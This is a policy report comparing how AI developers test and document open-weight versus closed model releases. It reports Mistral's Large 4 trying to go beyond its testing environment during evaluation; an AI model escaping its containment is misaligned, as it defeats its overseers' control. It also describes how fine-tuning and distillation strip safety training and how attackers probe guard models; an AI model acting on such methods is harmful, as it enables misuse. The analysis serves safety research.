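Of these three companies, only Mistral has described extra safety work before an open release. In October 2026 it gave outside security experts and government bodies a less restricted version of its new flagship, Mistral Large 4, before releasing the weights, though it has published little of what they found. xAI has a risk framework and has published model cards for closed Grok models, but it released the weights of an older Grok without reporting any new tests. Alibaba has published very few safety tests of its open or closed models. All three may do more than they publish. Alibaba in particular is legally required in China to test the services it offers, and it reports the results to regulators rather than to the public.

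### Alibaba

Alibaba, the Chinese retail and cloud company, releases its Qwen models in many sizes. The open ones include Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, from February 2026, and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, closed. In October 2026, Mistral claimed to beat a successor, Qwen3.8 Max, at programming, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*. Mistral named Qwen3.8 Max alongside an open-weight model from DeepSeek, so it may be open too.

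Alibaba's most informative safety results date from its 2024 technical report on Qwen2, which compared how often Alibaba's largest open model, GPT-4 and Mistral's Mixtral gave harmful answers about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. Qwen2 did slightly better than GPT-4 and much better than Mixtral, though Alibaba acknowledged that the model still needed a lot of improvement on pornography. Like Google's tests of Gemma 4, these were tests for forbidden content. Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 and its announcement of the closed Qwen3-Max are almost entirely about ability. Alibaba doesn't seem to have published results from adversarial fine-tuning, or from tests of whether its open or closed models could help with weapons or hacking.

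Alibaba doesn't seem to have published a frontier safety framework either. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared eight developers with the EU's Code of Practice, which asks companies, for example, to base release decisions on whether a model's risks are acceptable. The institute listed a framework for each of the five American companies and none for the three Chinese ones, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba may have internal rules for release decisions, but outsiders can't tell whether those rules differ for open weights.

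Much of the public evidence about dangerous abilities in open Qwen models comes from Alibaba's competitors. OpenAI compared its retrained gpt-oss with Qwen3 Thinking, and Meta compared Muse Glimmer with Qwen3.6-27B. Meta's results are mildly reassuring, since Qwen scored below both Glimmer and Gemma on five of the six biology and chemistry tests. But neither company retrained Qwen before testing it. Competitors have little reason to test Alibaba's closed models this way, because someone who wants to misuse a model without supervision would choose among models they can download. So the open Qwen models have probably had more published testing for dangerous abilities than the closed ones.

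Chinese law requires a different kind of safety work, mainly through the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Özcan and colleagues note that the measures apply to both open and closed models, and focus more on content control, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing for unexpected abilities. The duties apply when a service is offered to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. The accompanying technical standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

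Uploading weights does not count as offering such a service, and neither does running a downloaded model privately. The duties therefore apply to Alibaba's chatbot and to a Chinese start-up that builds a public chatbot on Qwen, but not to a hobbyist running Qwen in Berlin. In practice the difference is smaller, because Alibaba also hosts many of its open models on its own cloud and Chinese companies want to build on models that can pass the assessment. Alibaba therefore has a reason to train both its open and closed models to refuse, but the rules give it almost no reason to find out what a retrained copy of an open model could do.

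### Mistral

Unlike most of the seven developers, Paris-based Mistral has made its best general model open. It kept Mistral Medium 3 closed in May 2025 but released Medium 3.5 as open weights in April 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026), and Large 4 in October. Its closed models now include older ones and a version of Large 4 specialised for hacking.

Mistral and xAI both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, agreeing to set out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues found that Mistral had published only a framework for moderating prompts, with no tests of dangerous capabilities. That fell short of its commitment. None of the blog posts that Mistral (2026) listed up to 24 August 2026 has a title that suggests a framework with such thresholds, although one introduces Shieldstral, an open guard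 model. A framework could be in Mistral's online "AI Governance Hub", which holds material on governance and risk, according to Red Hot Cyber.

The EU's Code of Practice, which Mistral reportedly committed to, requires developers of models with systemic risk to write a safety framework. Mistral Large 4 is probably such a model. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors. At about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second each and 40% efficiency, they would reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about a month. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that Mistral's documents don't include the model's classification. If the model does have systemic risk, Mistral may have written a framework that only regulators have seen.

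Mistral's changelog gives an unusually clear record of safety work on its hosted service. Mistral launched a moderation tool in November 2024, then replaced it in March 2026 and let customers set their own guardrails for each request. In September 2024 it blocked a technique that could have leaked the data of users who pasted a malicious prompt into its chatbot, Le Chat. A year later it began padding the pieces of text it streams to customers, because Microsoft researchers had reported that eavesdroppers could learn something from their lengths. So although Mistral releases its flagship model openly, its continuing, dated safety work is mainly on the servers it controls.

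### How Mistral prepared Large 4 for release

Mistral offered a preview of Large 4 through its interface on 6 October 2026. According to Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions*, Mistral planned to release the weights on 27 October, after cybersecurity experts and government authorities had tested a version with fewer restrictions. It released them on 29 October, two days late but still in line with its looser promise of the end of the month. Mistral doesn't seem to have explained the delay.

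The testers had the same model with limited moderation and expanded hacking abilities, Computertrends reports. For an open release, this is a better test than attacking the ordinary product, because the modified model is closer to what a downloader could make. The test resembles Meta's test of Muse Spark 1.1 without refusal training, except that people outside the company did at least some of the work. Mistral hasn't explained in any detail how it expanded the hacking abilities, so it is unclear how close the test comes to OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss.

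Mistral has also published little about the results. It said that testing with governments and corporate users had helped improve the model's performance, according to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*. It acknowledged that the model could make real attacks easier and said it had adjusted its safeguards, according to news.at. But there doesn't seem to be a report from the testers, or a safety document separate from the model card and announcement. The developer changelog entries between 6 and 22 October cover other topics, though a safety report wouldn't normally appear there. Outsiders don't know how many hours the testers spent, which attacks worked, or what finding would have made Mistral keep the weights private. Mistral announced a release date before the tests, which suggests that it expected to release the weights in any case. However, ITPro's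 *Meet Le Chonk* said the weights would follow once the security tests were complete.

The model also changed while people were testing it. Mistral was still running reinforcement learning (training on the results of the model's own attempts) when the preview came out, and it expected large improvements within weeks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which measures how well a model works through a computer's command line, the score rose from 28% in the preview to 41% in the released version, according to Le Café du Geek's *Mistral Large 4 dévoile ses poids* (2026). Command-line work is central to hacking, so if the testers spent most of their time on the preview, they underestimated what Mistral released. Mistral may have repeated the important tests on the final weights, but it hasn't said so.

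Mistral says its released model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest rate it measured among open models. It had earlier reported that the preview resisted 93.3% of attacks on a public test from the security company Lakera. It also reported a score of 1.691 out of 2, higher than any earlier Mistral model's, on KORA, a benchmark of how responsibly a model treats its users.

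The refusal figure is hard to interpret because Mistral also advertises Large 4 as a model that doesn't refuse security work. It reports that the model solved 93% of Cybench. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they declined the tasks. Mistral argues that defenders often have to prove a flaw is real before they fix it, and that losing access to a model during an incident is itself a security risk. This is a good argument, and Hugging Face's difficulty in using closed models after the July attack supports it. But attackers also prove that flaws are real. A model can only distinguish them from defenders by what the user tells it, so an attacker who claims to own the target could look like a defender. The 96.6% probably shows that Large 4 refuses people who are open about harmful intentions.

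Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of the same Cybench set in July, and Meta then said that it couldn't rule out "high risk" for hacking without safeguards. Meta treated the score as a reason for caution with a closed model, while Mistral used a similar score to promote an open one. The two companies may have run the test differently, and one benchmark is weak evidence of real danger.

The firm Artificial Analysis tested the preview independently, and the table uses its results as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. In CyberGym, a model reproduces a real flaw in open-source software and then repairs it. The index is the average of the three tests.

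| Model | Weights | CWE-Bench | DeepsecBench | CyberGym | Index |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | Closed | 68% | 27% | 74% | 56 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | Open | 63% | 26% | 79% | 56 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | Closed | 57% | 24% | 78% | 53 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | Open | 56% | 20% | 74% | 50 |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | Open from 29 October | 51% | 16% | 82% | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | 63% | 37% | 0% | 33 |
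| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 58% | 27% | 1% | 29 |

Large 4 scores lowest of the seven on the first two tests and highest on CyberGym, where Astra and Opus declined tasks. Mistral's claim to be among the world's top five on this index therefore depends partly on refusals by stronger models. On the two tests that refusals don't seem to have affected, Astra averages 50% and Large 4 about 34%.

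The table also supports the best argument for releasing Large 4, which is that it probably added little to what an attacker could already do. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was already available to download, scored higher overall, and was almost as good at reproducing flaws. GLM-5.3-Flash came within eight points of Large 4 on CyberGym at about a third of the size, so more people could afford to run it. Mistral doesn't seem to have presented a marginal-risk assessment, though, and it has publicly emphasised how far ahead the model is.

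### The version Mistral kept back

Not all of Mistral's models are open. It built a variant of Large 4 for advanced security work, such as testing a company's defences by breaking in. Le Café du Geek reports that only selected partners can use it, under contract and only against systems they own or have permission to attack. Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telecoms company, is the first European partner. It plans to control access, keep records of what the model does, and leave critical actions to human experts.

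This is similar to how OpenAI handles GPT-6 Cyber, and it shows that Mistral thinks some level of hacking ability shouldn't be available to everyone. How much the restriction achieves depends on how far the variant is ahead of the open model. If the variant mainly refuses less, a downloader can get most of the difference by training away the open model's refusals, which takes little computing power. If the difference comes from specialised training, a downloader would need suitable data and a lot of computing power, since even running Large 4 takes about eight graphics processors. OpenAI found that specialised training hardly improved gpt-oss at hacking, but Large 4 is much stronger and may gain more. Mistral could show how far ahead the variant is by publishing both versions' scores on the same tests.

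Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters that Large 4 had tried to go beyond its testing environment, which Mistral expected and prevented, according to Cybernews. After the release, he said that "it's impossible to contain access" once a model is out, according to CNA. These remarks imply that whoever runs a downloaded copy has to contain it. An experienced security company can probably do that, but a small business that connects the model to its own systems may not know it needs to. Mistral doesn't seem to have published a description of the incident that would help.

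### xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI keeps its current models closed. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) uses the name SpaceXAI for the company. xAI launched Grok 4.6 in August 2026, and Grok 4.7 was available by October. It has released the weights of models including Grok-1, in March 2024, and Grok 2, in August 2025.

xAI published a Risk Management Framework on 20 August 2025. It covers malicious use and loss of control, and its criteria for deployment include two numerical limits. A system should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted requests in xAI's tests, and it should lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The limits are unusually concrete, which makes them easy to check, although lying in just under half of such cases isn't a demanding standard.

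The limit on restricted requests suits a closed model much better than an open one. xAI can meet it for a closed model with refusals and with filters on its servers, and it filtered questions about biological and chemical weapons on Grok 4. An open model could meet the limit at release and exceed it after someone retrained it. A limit on what the model knows or can do would be more useful for open weights.

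xAI dated its model card for Grok 4 the same day as the framework, about six weeks after the model had launched. The card covers refusals, hijacking by hidden instructions, honesty, and knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. xAI published similar cards for later versions of Grok 4 that year.

Three days after the framework came out, xAI released the weights of Grok 2. The Hugging Face page describes Grok 2 as a model that xAI trained and used in 2024, explains how to download and run it, and gives the licence, but contains no safety results. xAI doesn't seem to have reported new tests of Grok 2 or an assessment of the release against the framework. Musk said at the time that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, but he didn't name any test it would have to pass.

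Skipping the tests probably did little harm, because Grok 2 was a year old and stronger open models were available, including gpt-oss, which OpenAI had released less than three weeks earlier. xAI couldn't have relied on Grok 4's results, since Grok 4 was acceptable partly because of its filters. It would have needed to show either that Grok 2 lacked the dangerous knowledge or that existing open models already offered as much, and a page of comparisons might have been enough.

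Grok-1 came with even less protection. xAI released it as it came out of the main training run, without any training for conversation, so it had no trained refusals to remove. That is defensible for a weak model that researchers want to study, but it would be much harder to defend for a model like Grok 4.

The closed Grok is also more permissive about hacking than its main American rivals. Grok 4.7 solved 74% of the CyberGym tasks, which Astra and Opus mostly declined. xAI may still monitor its users and ban those who attack real targets, which the benchmark doesn't measure. But if a closed model performs these tasks on request, keeping it closed protects the public less than people might assume, mainly by letting xAI see who is asking.

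xAI has also used openness to repair its reputation. In July 2026 users discovered that Grok Build, its programming assistant, uploaded every file in the folder they were working in to xAI's cloud storage, and one user reported that this included passwords and private documents. xAI switched off the uploads, Musk promised to delete the data, and the company published the tool's source code, according to The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach*. Outsiders could then confirm that remnants of the upload function were still in the code but disabled. This was useful, but the code is ordinary software that people can read line by line. Publishing a model's weights doesn't let anyone check its behaviour nearly as easily.

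### Opening a model after a period of closed service

Mistral, xAI and Meta have sold access to a model before publishing its weights, which in principle gives them time to spot misuse and correct the model first. The table compares four cases.

| Model | Closed service began | Weights released | Interval | Safety work the developer reported for the open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | March 2024 | 4 months | None |
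| Grok 2 | August 2024 | August 2025 | 12 months | None |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | October 2026, as a later version | 6 months | Added safety training; evaluation against Meta's thresholds |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October 2026 | 29 October 2026, as an improved version | 23 days | Outside testing of a less restricted version; adjusted safeguards |

The length of the delay is a poor measure of care, since the longest delay came with no reported safety work and the shortest came with some. A long delay lowers the marginal risk only because rivals release stronger open models in the meantime, as with gpt-oss.

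A developer learns more from monitoring a model that gets more traffic. Suppose one request in a million reveals a serious new way to misuse a model, and the service handles 100,000 requests a day. The developer would expect about two such requests in 23 days, with a one in ten chance of seeing none, and about 36 in a year. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the developer notices every case, but it suggests that a three-week preview can reveal common problems and will often miss rare ones. Testing by experts, which Mistral arranged, is a better use of three weeks than waiting for rare misuse to turn up.

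If a developer announces when it will release a model's weights, a careful criminal has good reason to wait, because the hosted service keeps records and a downloaded copy doesn't. The people the developer most wants to observe are then the least likely to appear in its logs, however much traffic the service gets. The logs will still show careless misuse and ordinary accidents, which are worth fixing.

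The closed period before open release works best as a safeguard if the developer tests the exact version it will release and says in advance which results would stop the release. Mistral released a stronger version than its preview, and it named a release date without saying what would stop the release. Meta has thresholds but hasn't explained how Muse Spark Open met them. xAI had a year to take either step with Grok 2 but reported no tests of the release version and no stopping conditions.

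## How much of a closed model's safety work carries over to an open release?

A developer can easily reuse most of the materials and methods behind its closed models' safety, but it has to train refusals into each new model and test them there, because safe behaviour doesn't reliably pass from one model to another. Protections that run on its servers don't come with the downloaded model. This partly explains how a company can promise the same safety standards for its open and closed models while spending far less on the open ones. Among safeguards built into the weights, removing dangerous material from the training data has held up best against hostile retraining, but developers disclose little about how much of this filtering they do.

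### What developers reuse, redo and lose

| Safety work | In an open release | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Filters for training data | Reused | OpenAI applied GPT-4o's filters for weapons-related text to gpt-oss |
| Written rules on what to refuse | Reused | OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow its general safety policies |
| Safety training methods and examples | Reused | OpenAI trained gpt-oss with methods from its closed models |
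| Test sets | Reused | Meta ran Muse Spark's biology tests on Muse Glimmer |
| Red-team staff | Reused | One Microsoft team attacks both Phi and the models on Azure |
| Safety training run | Redone | Meta trained Glimmer itself on examples of safe conduct |
| Capability tests | Redone, or replaced by an inferred rating | Google reported hacking tests for Gemma 2 but not for Gemma 4 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Redone | OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b but not for gpt-oss-20b |
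| Filters on prompts and answers | Lost unless the host adds its own | OpenAI tells companies that run gpt-oss that they may need extra safeguards |
| Monitoring of live traffic | Lost | Meta watches traffic to its hosted Muse Spark, but can't watch downloaded copies |
| Account bans | Lost | OpenAI can ban a ChatGPT user but not someone running gpt-oss at home |

The reused work is mostly a one-time expense. Once a company has written a policy or built a test set, applying it to another model costs little. A company that releases only open models has to pay the full expense for them, so at a company that releases both, the closed line in effect subsidises the open one.

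However, safety work reused from a closed model may suit an open model badly. A developer can filter a closed model's training data lightly because it can also block dangerous answers on its servers, and it may want the model to be useful to biologists. If it applies the same filter to an open model, it no longer has the server-side blocking that made light filtering acceptable. OpenAI hasn't said whether it made the GPT-4o filter stricter for gpt-oss.

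### Four companies, four kinds of reuse

OpenAI reused methods from its closed models when it developed gpt-oss. It trained gpt-oss with techniques similar to those for its closed model o3, and OpenAI says this gave the open models a personality like that of the models in ChatGPT. For safety training it used deliberative alignment, in which a model learns the developer's safety rules and reasons about them before it answers. It also reused a demanding test set of long, realistic conversations that it had introduced for ChatGPT agent a few weeks earlier.

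On that set, gpt-oss-120b gave safe answers more often than the closed o4-mini in 9 of 11 categories, tied in one and did worse in one. The smaller gpt-oss-20b beat o4-mini in 7 categories. Its largest shortfall was on violent crime, where it answered safely 74% of the time, compared with 85% for o4-mini. So OpenAI's methods carried over well to the larger model and less evenly to the smaller one. Both models trailed o4-mini by a wide margin at resisting users who try to override a company's instructions, so the methods carried over poorly there, and OpenAI could find these differences only by testing the new models.

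Google reused research from Gemini 3 in Gemma 4, but Google DeepMind doesn't specify which safety data or training methods the two models share. The overlap may be large, but outsiders can only tell that Gemma's refusals needed their own tests, as any model's would.

*Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's card for a compressed version of its small open model, describes Glimmer as distilled from Muse Spark, which means that Glimmer learned from Muse Spark's outputs. Meta didn't rely on distillation to pass on Muse Spark's caution along with its abilities, since it gave Glimmer its own safety training. The benefits of data filtering may partly carry over, because Meta says it filters Muse Spark's training data, and Glimmer can't learn from Muse Spark what Muse Spark never knew. But Glimmer also learned directly from public data, data from other companies and information from Meta's own products, so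 it gets the full benefit of filtering only if Meta filtered that data too.

Microsoft generated much of Phi's training text with OpenAI models. Text from a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent probably contains few such explanations, which may work as an accidental filter. But training on this text doesn't seem to teach refusal. Microsoft also trained Phi-2 partly on synthetic text, and refusals became common only with Phi-3, after the break-fix cycle.

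### Does safe behaviour survive distillation?

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, took three small open models that already had safety training, from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, and trained them further on about 15,000 instructions that were not chosen to be harmful. One copy of each model learned only from the reference answers, which is ordinary fine-tuning. Another learned equally from the reference answers and from a larger model of the same family, by matching the probabilities the larger model gave to each possible next piece of text.

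The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, so a higher figure means a less safe model. In the chat format, each training example includes the markers that normally separate a user's message from the model's answer, which the plain format leaves out. All tests used the chat format, as real users would.

| Model | Test | Before | Fine-tuned, chat format | Distilled, chat format | Distilled, plain format |
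|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 27.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 14.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 | 19.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 | 34.9 |

In the chat format, both kinds of training made every model less safe on both tests, and in three of the twelve cases the rate of harmful answers more than tripled. Learning from a teacher with its own safety training preserved safety no better than ordinary fine-tuning, and for Llama it was clearly worse. The plain format reduced the safety of Gemma and Qwen much less, but it also improved the models' general usefulness less.

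Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the format of the student's training examples, but their figures suggest that the teacher's format mattered too. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was 18.3% when only the student used the chat format, 16.9% when only the teacher did, and 51.4% when both did. A choice that an engineer might regard as a technical detail therefore made about a threefold difference on this safety benchmark.

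These students already refused harmful requests, so the experiment measured how much safety they lost, not how much they could gain from a teacher. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) comes closer to measuring the gain. It trained a copy of Llama 3 8B only on the answers of Meditron-7B, an open medical model, then tested all three models on 50 harmful medical prompts. The student gave unsafe answers to 43, compared with 33 for the teacher and 23 for the original Llama. The test was small, and the teacher gave unsafe answers to two thirds of the prompts, so it had little safety to pass on.

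*DART* (2026) found a similar loss in a narrower task, judging when it is right to treat demographic groups differently. The student model learned the teacher's reasoning but not the unstated limits that kept the teacher's answers safe. The method then audits the student and repairs its failures. Accuracy rose from 39% in the starting model to 69% in the final one, which also gave less toxic answers.

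Distillation can also transfer safety if the developer distils safe behaviour. *SafeSteer* (2026) used as its teacher a version of the model steered so strongly towards refusal that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests. The students, built on four different models, learned the safe behaviour without learning to refuse everything.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) used several reasoning models to teach deliberative alignment to other models of various sizes, and found that the students' safety wasn't proportional to the teacher's size or ability. Weak teachers also reduced their students' general usefulness, and one student with 14 billion weights lost about half of it after learning from a teacher with 1.5 billion. A developer therefore can't assume that examples written by its closed flagship will make its open model as safe as the flagship.

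None of these experiments reproduces a large company's process of distilling first and then spending much more effort on safety training. They support Meta's decision to train Glimmer for safety directly, but they are more informative about what happens after release, when other people do the training. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) was published on launch day with fine-tuning examples, and gives the minimum hardware for light fine-tuning as one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A company that adapts Glimmer to read its invoices could weaken the refusals without noticing, whereas a developer that sells fine-tuning of a closed model can test the customer's version and keep its own filters in place.

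### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model, while filtering the training data is meant to keep it out. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) compared models trained with and without text on biology that could serve both medicine and weapons. The filtered models did as well as the others on general tests but scored poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, even after adversarial fine-tuning for up to 10,000 weight updates on 300 million tokens.

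By comparison, Casper and colleagues report that people have consistently undone ordinary safety training within dozens of steps, and that the best defences added after the main training run have lasted only several hundred steps when outsiders attacked them. O'Brien co-wrote that survey, so its favourable assessment of filtering isn't fully independent. But a later paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), cites two 2026 studies that also found filtering more durable, taking orders of magnitude more fine-tuning computation to undo than other safeguards.

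Filtering has several limits, some of them serious for models released in 2026:

- Ten thousand steps may not be much of an obstacle. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. It is unclear how hard it would be for an attacker to collect suitable training data, which may be the larger obstacle.
- A filtered model can still read. O'Brien and colleagues found that theirs answered the dangerous questions well when given the relevant textbook or paper. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a web browser, so it can look up some of what it doesn't remember. Experts search better than novices, and an ignorant model may search badly too, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.
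- It suits biology better than hacking. Offensive hacking and defence draw on much the same knowledge, so a filter that removed one would probably damage the other.
- Mistakes are expensive. A developer may discover that its filter let too much through, or removed too much, only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

Some methods that disrupt how a trained model processes dangerous topics stopped O'Brien's models from using a supplied textbook, but fine-tuning could undo them. *Deep Ignorance* treats filtering and disruption as complementary because filtering protects against retraining, while disruption helps when the model is given the dangerous information directly. An attacker who retrains the model and then gives it a textbook could still get past both, and no available safeguard addresses that combination.

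The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on genetic sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers later fine-tuned it on the missing genomes and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without this filtering, so the result doesn't show how much harder the filtering made misuse.

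For a company that releases both open and closed models, the main difficulty with filtering training data is timing. Filtering has to happen before the main training run, so an open model made from a closed one inherits whatever the company decided for the closed one. A company that wants its closed model to help vetted biologists would have to train a second model without dangerous biological knowledge, or release an open one that has it. A newer technique might avoid this choice by steering the dangerous knowledge into a small set of weights during training, so that the developer can remove them afterward. One training run could then produce a complete model for trusted customers and a reduced one for everybody else. None of the seven developers seems to have reported using this technique for an open release.

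Four of the seven developers report some selection of training data for safety. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports of the ten most-downloaded open model families of 2025. OpenAI's report on gpt-oss and Microsoft's on Phi-4 each had a paragraph on it, while Google's on Gemma 3 and Alibaba's on Qwen3 had one to three sentences. Some of the paragraphs in the survey describe safety data added later in training, which doesn't protect against retraining the way filtering does. Meta wasn't in the survey, and its statement about filtering concerns the closed Muse Spark. Muse Spark Open probably inherits that filtering, though Meta doesn't say which topics it removes. Mistral and xAI don't appear to have described such filtering for Mistral Large 4 or Grok 2.

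These short accounts omit details an outsider would need, such as how much text the filter removed, how many dangerous documents it missed, and whether the finished model knows less as a result. OpenAI does name the subject it filtered, hazardous biological knowledge. It is also the only one of the four companies to have published a study of what hostile retraining could do to its model, and in that study one version of filtering was ineffective.

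### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can instead try to make the finished model hard to retrain. Some methods simulate an attack during safety training and reward the model for staying safe afterwards. Others scramble the model's internal processing when a harmful topic comes up. Both kinds would suit an open release based on a closed model, because the developer could add them at the end without repeating the main training run.

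Safeguards designed to resist tampering haven't worked well so far. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering. For each kind, they tried many settings and kept the most harmful result that left the model's general ability mostly intact. All 21 models, including five that other researchers had strengthened against tampering, lost their safeguards to at least one kind. Most of the models were small, with at most 8 billion weights.

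The many uncensored models on Hugging Face show that the weakness isn't just a laboratory finding.

These results are less optimistic than earlier ones because researchers who propose a defence usually test it against the attacks they had in mind. Hossain and colleagues instead searched for the attack that worked best on each model, as someone determined to misuse it would. They found no simple rule for which models resist attacks better. Safety and instruction training seemed to have opposite effects on Llama 3 and Qwen3, so a developer can't assume that what strengthened one model will strengthen the next.

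None of the ten reports that Casper and colleagues examined, which cover OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba up to October 2025, mentions training against tampering. A company may use such methods without saying so, but it would have little reason to hide a success. Meta's extra safety training for Muse Spark Open could include some resistance to tampering, though Meta describes it only as additional safety work. Developers may have judged that the methods aren't worth the loss in general ability. Casper and colleagues add that private companies have limited incentives to do this research, and that researchers risk spending a lot of effort on a defence that can only withstand attacks up to a point.

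### Guard models

Developers can replace some of the lost server-side filters by publishing a guard model, a separate model that labels a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe. The company running the main model decides what to do with the label. At least five of the seven developers have published one:

- Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023, sorts prompts and answers by a list of hazard categories.
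- Google's ShieldGemma does similar work for Gemma and other models.
- OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy written by whoever deploys it and reasons about whether a message breaks the policy.
- Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a middle category for controversial messages, so that a strict service can block them and a lenient one can let them through.
- Mistral's Shieldstral came out in 2026.

Suppose a model wrongly answers 10% of harmful requests and a guard catches 90% of those answers. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, 100 get past the model alone and 10 get past both. The real figure would probably be higher, because a disguise that fools the model may also fool the guard. The same guard might wrongly block 1% of harmless requests. A service with 100,000 harmless requests a day would then turn away 1,000 of them, and its owner might reasonably decide that the guard isn't worth it. (All of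 these numbers are invented.)

A guard also takes up memory, which is scarce on a personal computer. Meta designed the smaller version of Glimmer for graphics cards with 24 gigabytes, and estimates that it needs about 20 when image input and the add-on that speeds it up are running. An 8-billion-weight guard compressed to four bits per weight would fill the remaining four gigabytes, leaving no room for its working memory. The smallest Qwen3Guard has only 0.6 billion weights, but smaller guards are likely to miss more. Many of Glimmer's intended users would have to give up speed or features to follow Meta's advice to add guardrails.

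Guard models are most useful when run by companies that host an open model for the public, because these companies have the hardware, a reputation to protect, and customers who can't switch the guard off. Someone who downloads the model to misuse it will leave the guard out. Publishing a guard also helps attackers, who can test thousands of disguised requests against their own copy without anyone noticing. Developers therefore have a reason to keep the filters on their closed models private and publish a different guard for their open ones.

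## How much do developers publish about open models compared with closed ones?

Google and Meta publish far more about the safety of their closed flagships than about their open models. OpenAI, by contrast, published safety information on the same three dangers for gpt-oss as for GPT-5. For gpt-oss, it also reported adversarial fine-tuning, the one test that no closed model's documents seem to include. Microsoft's accounts of its open and closed models are too different to compare.

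### When the documents came out

| Model | Access | Main safety documents | Wait after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Open | Model card | None |
| GPT-5 | Closed | System card | None |
| Gemma 4 | Open | Model card; technical report | Two to four months for the technical report |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | Model card; framework report | 12 days at most |
| Muse Glimmer | Open | Model card | None, or a few days |
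| Muse Spark Open | Open | Model card; full report promised | None for the card; full report apparently still missing after six weeks |
| Muse Spark | Closed | Safety and preparedness report | 20 days |

Microsoft isn't in this table because it released MAI-Thinking-1 in stages, so the length of any wait depends on which date one counts from.

Meta released *Introducing Muse Spark* on 8 April 2026 and the safety report 20 days later, on 28 April, so the reported three-week delay is correct to within a day. The reported length of 158 pages is also consistent with the contents list, which puts the last appendix on page 156.

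Google released the first Gemma 4 models in April 2026 and their technical report in July, a delay of about three months (between 62 and 121 days). For the 12-billion-weight version, which Google added on 3 June, the delay was one to two months. The delay affected almost no safety information, because the report's safety section closely follows the model card. The wait was much shorter for Google's closed model, Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*. Both of its safety documents date from the same month.

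Meta has twice announced safety conclusions about a model before publishing the evidence. When it launched the closed Muse Spark, it said that the model lacked the autonomy to carry out its framework's hacking and loss-of-control scenarios and that a full report would follow, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. It did the same with Muse Spark Open in October. The promised full report doesn't appear to have come out by the start of December, so the wait is already more than twice as long as for the closed model. Meta's October announcement did, however, link to a methodology report for the performance benchmarks.

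A late report matters more for an open model, because an outside expert who finds a serious error in the report can only improve the next release. However, the open release has the advantage that anyone with enough hardware has been able to test Muse Spark Open since October without waiting for Meta, though such tests don't show why Meta considered the model acceptable.

Meta also has a shorter format it could have used. Its June report on Muse Spark's longer-reasoning mode covers what Meta describes as a targeted subset of tests, those most relevant to that mode and how people would use it. Muse Spark Open is a version of a model Meta had already assessed, so a similar report could have focused on what changes when anyone can download the weights.

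### The checklist

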